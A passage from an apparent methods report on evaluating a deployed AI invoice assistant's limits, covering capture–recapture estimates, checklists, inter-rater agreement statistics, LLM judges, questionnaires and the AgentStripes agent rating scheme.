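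The estimate is rough, since it would have been 40 if the two evaluators had shared three limits and 24 if they had shared five. A common correction for small samples gives about 28, with a 95% range from the 18 already found to about 41. The estimate also depends on how the evaluators describe their findings. If A reports "misreads invoices from Polish suppliers" and B reports "ignores dates written with dots", somebody has to decide whether those are one limit or two.

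The formula assumes that B's chance of finding a limit doesn't depend on whether A found it. A shared list breaks this assumption. Suppose the assistant has 30 limits, 12 in areas the list covers and 18 elsewhere. Working from the list, each evaluator finds three quarters of the first group and one sixth of the second, or 9 + 3 = 12 limits. On average, 12 × (3/4)² + 18 × (1/6)², or about 7.25, of these limits will be found by both. The formula then gives 144 / 7.25, or about 20 limits in all. A and B have found nearly 17 different limits between them, so they conclude that about three remain, when about 13 do.

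In general, let p and q be the average chances that A and B find a limit, and let c be the covariance between those chances across all the limits, which is positive when the limits that A is likely to find are also the ones B is likely to find. The estimate then comes out near

N × pq / (pq + c)

In the example, p and q are both 0.4 and c is about 0.08, so the estimate is only two thirds of the true value. If A and B followed the same list exactly and reported the same 12 limits, the estimate would be that none remain, and they would both miss the credit notes while feeling sure of their work.

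Working without a list doesn't guarantee independence either. In the CheckList trial, the six unaided testers stayed in the same three or four areas, so their overlap would have suggested that little was left to find. The estimate also falls when some limits are obvious to everybody and others to nobody. Splitting the work raises it. If A takes scans and B takes foreign suppliers, their findings will barely overlap and the formula will give an absurdly high figure. When two people have tested the same ground separately, the estimate is probably a minimum. People in medicine and usability testing have been counting omissions for much longer.

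### The case that lists narrow attention

Testers may stop looking once they have ticked the last item on a list, and the evidence for this is suggestive. Rastogi and colleagues saw testers who were given 13 topics skip the open exploration that others began with. In Weaver's trial, students who tested the feminism task with the tool rarely explored science and engineering, though students without it often did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the tool's suggestions anchored the students who used it. Its lists also missed about one in ten of the concepts that students came up with on their own. Weidinger and colleagues expect that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when parameters constrain them, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as inspiration.

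Organisations can give testers a reason to stop early. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) use organisational theory to warn that red teaming can become a formality, with people working to comply with the process rather than to uncover risks. A completed grid is good evidence of compliance, and a manager who wants to launch a product may not ask what it left out. They also report, from interviews with 17 practitioners in China, that risks to vulnerable users often go unnoticed until after release. However, they cite research by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates improved the performance of non-expert red teamers, so newcomers may need templates even if specialists find them constraining.

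The objection holds only if people without a list look more widely, and the evidence is against that. Unaided testers in the CheckList trial covered 3.2 capabilities on average. Weaver's students returned to ideas they had already had, and the red teamers in the two exercises with loose instructions concentrated on a few themes. Lists can also prompt ideas that are not on them. The trial's testers and the Microsoft team both thought of tests that CheckList's designers had not. A list probably does narrow attention compared with an ideal explorer's, but most evaluators fall short of that ideal and work to a deadline.

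How much a list constrains testers also depends on how it is written. Software testers who explore without scripts often work from a test charter, which states the mission and plan for one session but leaves the individual tests open. For *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing*, Ghazi, Garigapati and Petersen (2017), two of whom also worked on the Ericsson exercise, interviewed nine practitioners. They collected 30 factors that influence a charter's design, such as known bugs and the time available, and 35 things a charter may contain, such as priorities, open questions and what the session will leave out. Each addition to a charter, such as a prescribed technique, leaves less room to explore, as on the Ericsson scale. Most of the interviewees were enthusiasts for exploratory testing, and the researchers left the question of which contents make testing effective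 to later work.

A charter for A might read: "Spend an hour finding out where the assistant gives wrong payment dates on scans. Look hardest at handwritten corrections. Note anything odd about other documents, but do not pursue it. Totals are out of scope." This keeps A working in a neglected area without dictating what A types, and the line about odd documents means a credit note might still get into the report.

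Another answer to the objection is to add a free phase to the listed one. If A and B explore first, separately and without the list, they bring their own ideas before the list can anchor them. Their findings are then as independent as they are likely to get, so they should apply capture–recapture at this point, before working through the list. If they had estimated that 12 limits remained and the list turned up 15 new ones, they would know the estimate was too low. If they instead explore after the list, they can see which cells are full and spend their time on the gaps, and they will have learned enough about the system to ask better questions. The drawback is that the list has already shaped what they think of as a gap.

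None of these studies compared the two orders, or compared a mixed session with a list-only session of the same length. Splitting a two-hour session also halves the time for each part, and in Weaver's study half an hour was too short for students' extra ideas to lead them to more failures. Still, there is a strong case for a free phase when missing a limit would have serious consequences, and putting it first also lets testers estimate what is missing. The company should record which phase found each limit. After a few evaluations it would know whether its list finds things that free testing does not, and it could add a row for any limit that only the free phase found, like the credit notes.

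## Do checklists and rubrics make evaluators agree?

A checklist can get two testers to check the same things without getting them to agree on the results. Suppose A and B both check the invoice assistant on the same 50 capabilities, such as reading a due date from a clean PDF, and mark each one "reliable" or "unreliable". If they give the same mark on 45, their agreement is anywhere from 0.23 to 0.90, depending on the statistic.

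### One case, six measures

| | B: reliable | B: unreliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliable | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| A: unreliable | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 4 | 50 |

Percentage agreement is 45/50, or 90%. Most of that would have happened anyway. A marks 94% of capabilities reliable and B marks 92%, so if both had scattered their marks at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08, or about 87%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was possible:

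κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance (0.8696 before rounding). Kappa is low because A and B agree about which capabilities work but not about which don't. Between them they marked six capabilities unreliable, but both marked only one of those six. For a company that wants to know the assistant's limits, that disagreement matters more than the 90% observed agreement.

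Kappa depends on how common the limits are, so a kappa from a weak system isn't comparable to one from a strong system. If the assistant had been much worse, with both evaluators marking 23 capabilities reliable and 22 unreliable and disagreeing on the other five, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is also unstable when limits are rare. If A had agreed with B on just one of the three capabilities that only B marked unreliable, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. If they had disagreed on the one limit they both marked, it would have fallen slightly below zero.

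| Measure | What it assumes about chance | Value here | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Ignores it | 0.90 | Looks high when nearly every item gets the same mark |
| Cohen's kappa | Each evaluator marks at random at their own rate | 0.23 | Can look low, and swing widely, when one mark is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Both mark at random at one pooled rate | 0.24 | The same |
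| Gwet's AC1 | Chance agreement is small when one mark dominates | 0.89 | Stays high even if the evaluators never agree on a limit |
| Randolph's kappa | Every mark is equally likely | 0.80 | Nearly the same as for percentage agreement |
| Intraclass correlation | None; compares the spread between items with the total spread | 0.24 | Falls when the items are alike; pooling can hide weak spots |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, here 1 − 0.100/0.132. It copes with any number of evaluators, with missing marks and with ordered scores, which makes it more flexible than kappa, but it reacts to rare limits in much the same way. (Fleiss's kappa, another relative, extends the idea of chance correction to groups of evaluators.)

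Gwet's AC1 was designed for cases like this one. It sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "reliable" marks. Here π is 0.93, so chance agreement is 0.13 and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is a fairer measure than kappa of whether A and B usually give the same mark. But it would still be about 0.86 if they had agreed on no limit at all, with 44 joint "reliable" marks and six disputes.

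The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores, such as marks out of five. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. The version usually used for this purpose measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one evaluator always scores one point lower than another, which would not affect an ordinary correlation.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that a pooled agreement figure can mislead. Six language models each scored items from six benchmarks. On a 0-to-5 scale, the panel's intraclass correlation was 0.94 over all the items. It was 0.97 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but 0.57 for judging the quality of summaries. These figures are for the average of the six judges' scores. By the standard conversion, the correlation for a single judge on the summaries would be only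 about 0.18.

In the same study, two measures of agreement gave different results. Li and colleagues compared the models' average scores with those of twelve graduate students. The typical gap was about 10% of the scale for both summaries and sentence pairs, but the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for summaries and 0.91 for sentence pairs. The likely reason is that the summaries varied less in quality, so an error of the same size hid more of the difference between them.

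Any single number could mislead readers here. A and B should publish the four counts in their table so that readers can calculate any of these measures. They should also report how many limits they both found.

### How much of the spread comes from the evaluator?

An agreement statistic shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. For that, statisticians split the variance of the scores into components. Suppose several evaluators each test several systems, perhaps more than once. The score that evaluator e gives to system s on run r is

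X = μ + Sₛ + Eₑ + (SE)ₛₑ + εₛₑᵣ

where μ is the overall average and S is how much better or worse the system really is. E is the evaluator's general severity or skill, which moves all of that evaluator's scores up or down. SE is the interaction, a leaning that shows up only with particular systems, for instance because A's style of prompting suits one assistant and not another. The last term, ε, is run noise, such as the randomness in the system's own answers.

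In an invented example, these terms have variances of 60, 25, 20 and 15 squared percentage points. The reliability of one evaluator's score is the system's variance divided by the total, 60/120, or 0.50. Averaging the scores of n evaluators divides every variance except the system's by n. The example also assumes that a checklist halves the evaluator and interaction variances.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
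|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 60 / (60 + 25 + 20 + 15) | 0.50 |
| One evaluator, five runs of each system | 60 / (60 + 25 + 20 + 3) | 0.56 |
| One evaluator with the checklist | 60 / (60 + 12.5 + 10 + 15) | 0.62 |
| Two evaluators | 60 / (60 + 60/2) | 0.67 |
| Three evaluators | 60 / (60 + 60/3) | 0.75 |
| Two evaluators with the checklist | 60 / (60 + 37.5/2) | 0.76 |

On these numbers, the checklist is worth somewhat less than a second evaluator, and adding it to a pair of evaluators is worth about as much as adding a third. An extra evaluator adds the same cost to every evaluation, while most of the cost of a checklist comes once, in writing it, piloting it and training people to use it. Someone still has to keep it up to date, and each test may take longer. A company that will test one assistant once should probably hire another evaluator, but a checklist is probably the better choice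 for one that tests thirty a year.

The reliability figures also ignore omissions, and evaluators who share a checklist may agree better while missing the same things.

If A tests every system, A's severity affects them all equally and cancels out when they are compared. The interaction and the run noise remain, with a combined variance of 35. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this kind of model to benchmarks scored by a language model. It puts the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect between two systems at about 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the remaining variance. For A alone, that is 1.96 × √70, or 16 points. Only about 13% of randomly drawn pairs of systems from this population would really differ by that much. The smallest detectable difference falls to 9 points with three evaluators, and to 14 if A uses the checklist.

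Asking more questions averages out the luck of which questions came up, but it doesn't remove an evaluator's lean towards one system. A study can separate this evaluator-system interaction from run noise only if each evaluator tests each system more than once, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs.

The system component is usually the hardest to estimate, since a study may collect thousands of scores but cover only a handful of systems. It also depends on which systems take part, so reliability has the same problem as kappa. If the systems all performed similarly and their variance was 15 instead of 60, the reliability of one evaluator would drop from 0.50 to 0.20, even if evaluators worked just as carefully.

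Nobody seems to have published estimates of these four components for people testing deployed AI systems from start to finish, but estimates exist for model judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the variance in five models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, by source. The choice of judge contributed between 0.34 and 0.95 squared points, while differences between answers from the same model contributed at most 0.27. For two of the five models, the judge contributed slightly more than the question did.

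*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also found that the spread in scores between three judge models was 2 to 4 times the spread of one judge over ten runs. On faithfulness to a source text, one judge averaged 0.90 and another 0.82 for the same outputs. Averaging ten runs of either judge would give a stable score, but that score would still depend on the choice of judge.

Chance can also account for a large part of the variation in scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each. The intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77, so measurement error made up 42% and 23% of the variance in the scores, and the difference between an 8 and a 9 on a single run was almost meaningless.

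### Yes-or-no questions for model judges

A holistic score is a single overall mark, such as 4 out of 5 for fluency. Evaluators can instead break the judgement into small questions with checkable answers. *AutoChecklist* (2026) presents a software library that collects ten of the many methods for doing this. It argues that yes-or-no items avoid both the subjectivity of numerical scales and position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a pair.

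*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the idea with language models as judges. People first divide a quality into parts, such as fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability, and write yes-or-no questions for each part ("Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"). A language model then adds variations and more specific questions, and removes those that overlap or are irrelevant. The judge answers every question, and the score is the share answered yes, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

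Lee and colleagues had twelve judge models rate summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated, using the checklist and two methods that ask for a mark from 1 to 5. Average agreement between judges was 0.45 higher with the checklist, a very large gain. This seems to be because the checklist helped weak judges a lot and strong ones hardly at all. On the summaries, the judges' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 with one of the 1-to-5 methods and from 0.41 to 0.55 with the checklist, while GPT-4 Turbo only went from 0.51 to 0.52. The choice of judge therefore mattered less with the checklist.

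The checklist didn't always help. On the chatbot replies, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47 for one medium-sized model, Mistral-Small, and by 0.03 for a large one. Some of the gain in agreement may also come from averaging rather than from clearer criteria. The average of twenty yes-or-no answers is a smoother score than one mark out of five, just as a twenty-question exam is more reliable than a one-question exam. Comparing the checklist with twenty separate 1-to-5 marks would have been a stricter test.

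Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, studied when checklists are worth using. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, for example with longer lists or with the expected answer built into the questions, and tried them on eight judge models. The judges picked the better response in 885 pairs and, in a separate task, scored 250 responses from 1 to 5. Each judge evaluated every case ten times without a checklist, and the researchers then tried using the checklist only where those ten verdicts were inconsistent.

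When judges picked the better response, using checklists selectively significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Using no checklist gave the worst results for six of the eight judges, though the gains from checklists were small. When judges gave marks from 1 to 5, selective use did not significantly improve results in any of the 48 combinations, and the most basic way of writing the checklist was the worst option for four judges. No method of writing checklists was consistently the best.

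The human ratings may be part of the problem. The experts who set the standard for the second task agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier half and 0.52 on the harder half, and no judge can match an inconsistent standard very closely. Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time. In the checklists that had made things worse, about 40% of items lowered the match with human ratings. Yet when they read a sample of these harmful items, they considered over 85% usable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. Either the items had flaws that weren't apparent on reading, or the raters hadn't applied their own criteria consistently.

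The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Lee and colleagues mainly measured whether judges agree with one another, while Furuhashi and colleagues mainly measured whether judges agree with people. A checklist can easily improve reliability without improving validity by much.

The marking scale also affects agreement, though less. When Li and colleagues asked for the same judgements on different scales, agreement between the models and the students was 0.85 on a 0-to-5 scale, 0.84 on 0-to-100 and 0.81 on 0-to-10. The best scale varied by benchmark, so an evaluator should choose one, state it and avoid comparing scores across scales.

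An evaluator should test a model judge before comparing it with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends rewording the judge's prompt and checking that its scores hardly change, then estimating how much of the variance in the scores reflects real differences in quality. If the scores change with the wording, agreement with human ratings under one wording is partly luck.

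### When people do the scoring

There is less evidence on human evaluators, but it includes one careful experiment. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from a Llama model. The raters judged whether the answers were correct, were relevant to the question and warned about risks. They rated half of their answers as a whole, and rated up to six individual sentences in each of the others. Both methods used a detailed codebook. The table shows agreement between physicians as Randolph's kappa, with two figures for the sentence ratings because they were combined in two ways.

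| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Splitting the answer into sentences improved agreement on correctness but badly reduced agreement on relevance. Bologna and colleagues think this is because a rater can check a fact in one sentence, but whether the sentence is relevant depends on what surrounds it. The physicians' comments support this. Judging whether an answer warns about risks is harder still, because the rater has to notice what the answer should have included but didn't.

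Some caution is due about the gain in agreement on correctness, because the sentence method's average correctness ratings were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Nearly every sentence counted as correct, which easily raises Randolph's kappa. Two physicians who marked every sentence correct without reading it would have had a kappa of 1. The fall in agreement on relevance doesn't have this problem.

The method also changed whose answers scored highest for correctness. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians scored 0.78, well below the two models (0.92 and 0.93). When raters judged each sentence, the physicians scored 0.99 and the models 0.98 and 0.93. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality when they judged whole answers. The 0.99 seems more believable because the physicians' answers were the data set's reference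 answers, although nobody checked it independently.

Rating an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds, against 239 for rating it as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating every sentence. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same two sets of instructions, the sentence-by-sentence version did not consistently bring its ratings closer to the physicians'.

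A company testing an invoice assistant could split its evaluation the same way. A and B can check the dates and totals in a long answer one by one, but they should judge the answer as a whole when deciding whether it would have helped the employee who asked.

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated patients for medical students, provides smaller and weaker evidence. Two raters scored each of 12 dialogues from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fluency and coherence. The intraclass correlations were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04, which indicate essentially no agreement. On the exam checklist, with items such as whether the student had asked about allergies, a language model's scores for 67 recorded dialogues agreed moderately with a human examiner's (0.41), and well in the simpler scenarios that involved no documents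 (0.85). These results are consistent with the idea that checkable items are easier to agree on, but the study didn't test it, and the two sets of figures concern different qualities, dialogues and raters.

### Rewriting the questions people argue about

When a checklist's questions are vague, evaluators disagree about the individual items instead of the overall score. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tried to fix such a checklist in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. Reviewers use its 21 yes-or-no questions to check how well a certain kind of statistical study reports its methods. Five language models answered the questions for 38 published studies on post-traumatic stress that human experts had already assessed. The models nearly always matched the experts on some questions, but matched them about 10% of the time on the worst.

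The researchers read the models' explanations on the bad questions and kept finding the same few faults. One item asked whether a paper gave the number of cases per class "for all models tested". The judges answered yes because they saw the numbers for one or two models, while the experts answered no because they wanted the numbers for all of them. The researchers split the item into one for the final model and one for the rest. Eight experts commented on the draft. The four rules behind the revision apply to any scoring checklist, and the right-hand column shows how A might use them for the invoice assistant.

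| Rule | Draft item | Revised item |
|---|---|---|
| Replace vague terms with something a person can observe | Does the assistant cope adequately with scans? | Does it give the payment date printed on the scan? |
| Ask one thing at a time | Does it find the discount and apply it correctly? | Does it state the discount rate? Does it give the right discounted total? |
| Avoid "if this, then that" | If the terms are unusual, does it explain them? | Does it state the payment terms as the invoice gives them? |
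| Ask only about what the record contains | Did it understand the supplier's intention? | Does its answer quote the line on which the date depends? |

After the revision, Fleiss's kappa across the five models and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same 38 papers. It was 0.60 and 0.61 on new sets of papers about school achievement and youth crime. Each model's agreement with the expert also rose, with GPT-5 mini's going from 0.52 to 0.73.

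The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The revision dropped four questions that had caused trouble, and deleting the hardest questions raises agreement even if the remaining ones are no clearer. The human answers for the 38 papers came from the old list, and the researchers matched them to the new items afterwards. Ten of the 15 possible pairs among the six raters consist of two models, so Fleiss's kappa mostly reflects whether the models agree with each other. The study didn't test whether two people would agree more often with the new list.

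Better agreement on single items didn't always bring the models' overall rankings closer to the experts' either. The researchers ranked the papers by total score and compared the models' rankings with the experts'. On the post-traumatic stress papers, GPT-5 mini's agreement on single items rose sharply, but the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41. With only 38 papers, the drop could be partly chance.

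A and B can easily copy the method by scoring the same 20 answers, finding the items they disagree on, and checking whether the wording allowed both readings. But some items cause disagreement because they matter. If A and B disagree over "Does the assistant treat credit notes correctly?", they could raise kappa by deleting the question, but they would lose an important test.

### Comparing two systems instead of scoring one

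Judges may find it easier to say which of two transcripts is better than to give each a mark. In the variance model, comparison removes an evaluator's general severity, because someone who marks every transcript down by ten points lowers both equally. It does not remove the interaction between evaluator and transcript.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from AISI and several other groups, tested whether a judge could tell which models were more capable from how they solved problems, when all their answers were correct. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. The researchers took problems that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, and showed the judge only transcripts in which the newer models also succeeded. They then compared the judge's estimates with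 the models' measured ability on harder problems.

Across 16 newer models and four domains, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26 on the ability scale, compared with 1.01 for absolute marks on single transcripts. A baseline that assigned every newer model the average ability of the earlier ones had about five times the error of pairwise judging. Absolute marks weren't significantly better than that baseline.

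Judging in pairs did not always help. When the researchers repeated the exercise on earlier periods, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods they tested in mathematics and science. The judges of late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and solved problems in a way those judges hadn't seen before. Evaluators should expect the same failure whenever a new kind of system appears.

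Comparison also has practical drawbacks. It can show that one invoice assistant is better than another without showing whether either meets the company's absolute threshold of 80%. To address this, the study used earlier models of known ability as reference points. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 with five systems to 190 with twenty. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, someone has to present each pair in both orders, as Furuhashi and colleagues did.

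### Agreement on scores comes after elicitation

In the experiments on checklists and rubrics here, judges received finished material, such as a summary, an answer to a patient or a published paper. None of the experiments had two people elicit the material from a system themselves. Even a perfect scoring rubric cannot affect elicitation, because judges apply it afterward.

A and B could separate the two by each scoring both sets of transcripts. Suppose they get these results for payment dates:

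| | A scores them | B scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from A's testing | 85% | 83% |
| Transcripts from B's testing | 62% | 60% |

The evaluators agree to within two points across each row, so their scoring is fine. But the two scores in each column differ by 23 points, whoever did the scoring, because A typed complete questions and B copied the hurried ones that staff send. A study of scoring agreement would miss this gap because it compares scores only across the rows.

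The institutes in Singapore and South Korea had likewise agreed on scoring criteria but collected their transcripts with different test systems.

Suppose scoring accounts for only 5 of the 25 points of evaluator variance and 5 of the 20 points of interaction variance in the invented example, and elicitation accounts for the rest. If evaluators scored each other's transcripts, their reliability as scorers would be 110/120, or 0.92. A flawless rubric would raise that to 1.00, but it would raise the reliability of a complete evaluation by one person only from 0.50 to 60/110, or 0.55.

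## What can questionnaires add to testing?

A test shows how a system behaved on the cases the evaluator thought to try. A and B missed the credit notes because neither thought to test them, and better scoring would not have helped. A clerk who files credit notes every week could have told them in a minute. A questionnaire is an easy way to collect such knowledge. Its questions are mostly about what people have seen, done or can look up, unlike those used in expert elicitation of probabilities.

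### Who knows what

Five parties can answer questions about the invoice assistant. The table is based on reasoning about what each of them can observe, not on an experiment.

| Respondent | What they may know that a test would miss | How they are likely to err |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Faults seen in internal testing; features that are off by default | Wants to sell; describes the product as designed, not as this customer has set it up |
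| The organisation that runs it | The instructions and tools in force; the mix of documents; past incidents | Reports office policy as if it were practice |
| Users | Odd documents, hurried questions, the workarounds they have invented | Report only the errors they notice |
| The tester, after a session | Ideas dropped for lack of time; odd results outside the brief | Forgets failed attempts; overrates the ground covered |
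| The system itself | The instructions and tools it has been given; a rough sense of which tasks are hard | Usually overrates itself; may invent an answer |

Users' reports are the easiest to misread, because people notice some errors far more readily than others. Suppose in one month the assistant refuses 40 scans and adds 40 credit notes to what the company owes when it should subtract them. Staff notice every refusal but only one in twenty wrong totals, so they report 40 problems with scans and two with credit notes. Ranking the limits by number of complaints would put credit notes far down the list, although the two faults are equally common and the wrong totals cost more.

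A session log is more reliable than a tester's memory, so questionnaires are more useful when they ask for what only the tester can report, such as "What did you want to try but didn't?" NIST's ARIA pilot asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, which a transcript would also show.

### Writing one good question

Suppose A asks the developer, "Does the assistant handle scanned invoices well? Yes / No." The developer could honestly answer yes because most scans work, and the accounts office could honestly answer no because scans from one supplier never do, but neither answer would give A anything to check.

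A can repair the question by first replacing "handle well" with an observable behaviour, which is whether the assistant gives the payment date that appears on the page. A then states the conditions, because a developer who used a better scanner and a longer prompt may have seen results that the office will never get. Last, A asks for evidence and offers more than two answer options. The question now reads: "With the office's current instructions, when a member of staff uploads a scan with a handwritten correction and asks once for the payment date, does the assistant give the corrected date?"

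- **Can.** We checked, and it succeeds on most of them. (How many did you check, how many were right, and when?)
- **Cannot.** We checked, and it fails on most of them. (Attach one.)
- **Not tested.** Nobody has checked.
- **Not known.** Somebody may have checked, but I don't have the result. (Whom should we ask?)
- **Not applicable.** The assistant doesn't accept scans.

The extra answers matter when the results are added up. Suppose the developer answers 40 such questions with 24 "can", 4 "cannot", 9 "not tested" and 3 "not known". A yes-or-no form would force the developer to count the last 12 as either "can" or "cannot". The same assistant would pass 90% of the items if the developer counted all 12 as "can" and 60% if the developer counted them all as "cannot", and A could not tell from the form which had happened.

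"Cannot" needs some care too. An evaluator looking for the upper bound should read it as a report of one elicitation attempt.

### Fixed forms and branching interviews

Everyone who fills in a fixed questionnaire answers the same questions, so evaluators can count and compare the answers. But respondents can't raise matters that the form leaves out. An interviewer with a list of topics and the freedom to ask follow-up questions can hear about such matters, but different interviewers will follow up on different things.

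Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) turned this trade-off into a formula in *SparkMe*, which describes an AI interviewer. The value of an interview is

U = αC + γE − βL

where C is how fully it covers the topics on the list, E is how fully it covers relevant topics that the respondent raised, and L is its length. The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ to suit their purpose. Each topic scores between 0 and 1, so a passing mention counts for little.

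Suppose A asks a clerk 20 questions, with α = 1 and β = 0.1. A fixed form covers all 20 topics on A's list and finds nothing new, for a value of 20 − 2 = 18. A branching interview covers 14 of them and finds three topics that A had not thought of. If a new topic is worth the same as a listed one (γ = 1), the interview is worth 14 + 3 − 2 = 15, less than the form. If a new topic is worth three listed ones (γ = 3), the interview is worth 14 + 9 − 2 = 21, more than the form. The higher weight is probably more accurate for someone looking for omissions.

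SparkMe, an AI interviewer, periodically simulates several ways the conversation could continue and steers towards the most valuable. In tests on simulated respondents, it covered 4.7% more of the topic list than the best earlier AI interviewer, in fewer turns. Anugraha and colleagues then tried it on 70 people in seven professions, and people from the same occupations rated its interviews as better and more adaptive. These are experimental results, but the interviews were about how AI is changing people's work, and SparkMe was compared with other AI interviewers rather than a fixed form, so it is still a guess whether branching uncovers more functional limits.

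An easy compromise is to write the follow-up questions in advance. Everyone gets the same main questions, but an answer of "cannot" leads to a request for an example, and "not known" leads to a request for a name. The form can end with an open question, "What has the assistant got wrong that we have not asked about?", which would bring out the credit notes.

### AgentStripes: 40 questions and the evidence for each answer

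*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) took the request for evidence much further. Its method rates one released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". The method is in effect a fixed questionnaire of 40 items, which language models fill in from the agent's files. The paper calls these items capabilities, but they concern how well the developers built the agent, not what it can do. For example, they cover whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real effects wait for a person's approval.

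Every item gets two separate marks. The rating says how well the release meets the item, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The evidence level says how anybody knows, and each level carries a credit:

| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Could not be assessed | 0 |
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three items that no run could show) |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
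| A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or fully independent ones | 1.00 |

Each item's score is its rating divided by 3, times the credit. The overall score is the average of the item scores, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by how much harm a weakness could do and scaled to run from 0 to 100. An agent gets one stripe for every 12.5 points, but three gates can limit its total. An agent that lacks any of four basics, such as documented steps for running it, gets no stripes. One that is less than adequate on a main safety item gets at most one. No agent gets more than two until somebody has shown its safety behaviours in actual runs.

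Multiplying the rating by the evidence weight can score a safeguard that is only described in a manual above one that is visible in the code. If the invoice assistant's manual describes an excellent approval step for payments, and nobody has looked further, that step earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. An adequate approval step that a reader can see in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and report ratings and evidence separately beside the score.

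Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public agent projects, using only code and documentation. Three language-model judges rated each project from a selection of its files and had to quote text supporting each rating. A program confirmed that 99% of the quotations existed, but nobody has yet checked whether they justify the ratings. Naik and colleagues instructed the judges to abstain when the answer might be in a file they had not seen, which distinguished "absent" from "unassessed".

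Of the 30 projects, 17 received a level of one stripe and one received two. The other 12 received only a range, such as "zero to one", because the judges could not rate an item that a gate depended on. In every case, the missing material was in the project but not in the files the judges saw. If the gates had ignored unassessed items, 11 of the 30 reported levels would have been different.

The results also show why A should ask about behaviour under the current settings. Six of the seven frameworks in the sample (toolkits on which others build agents) failed the safety gate. Three of them failed only because a safeguard they include, such as a limit on the number of steps, is off by default. Their developers could truthfully have answered "yes" to "Does your product have a step limit?"

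### What the judges agreed on

A second panel of judges then rated the same projects. In some comparisons it saw the same files, and in others it saw mostly different ones.

| | Same files | Files changed for most projects |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Kappa for whether a gate item could be rated at all | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Projects that got the same level | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |

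The ratings look almost as consistent in the second column, yet the levels agreed only about as often as expected by chance. Alpha leaves out items that only one panel rated, and those were the items that changed the levels. Judges mostly agreed when they gave a rating, but they differed over when to answer "not known". An agreement figure for A's questionnaire should therefore count "not tested" and "not known" as separate answers.

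Agreement also varied widely between items. In the first panel, the median alpha was 0.81, but 10 of the 40 items fell below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. For one of these, on whether somebody else can run the agent, alpha was 0.50 even though 74 of the 80 ratings were identical and none was low enough to trigger the gate.

In the extreme case, suppose judges give 76 ratings on an item, in groups of two or three per agent, and 75 of them are a 2 and one is a 1. The observed disagreement is 2/76. The disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 75 × 1 / (76 × 75), which is also 2/76, so alpha is exactly 0.00. The same happens with any number of ratings if only one differs. An alpha of zero here does not mean the judges did badly. Alpha measures whether they can tell agents apart, and a single odd rating gives no evidence that they can, because no two judges gave a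 1 to the same agent.

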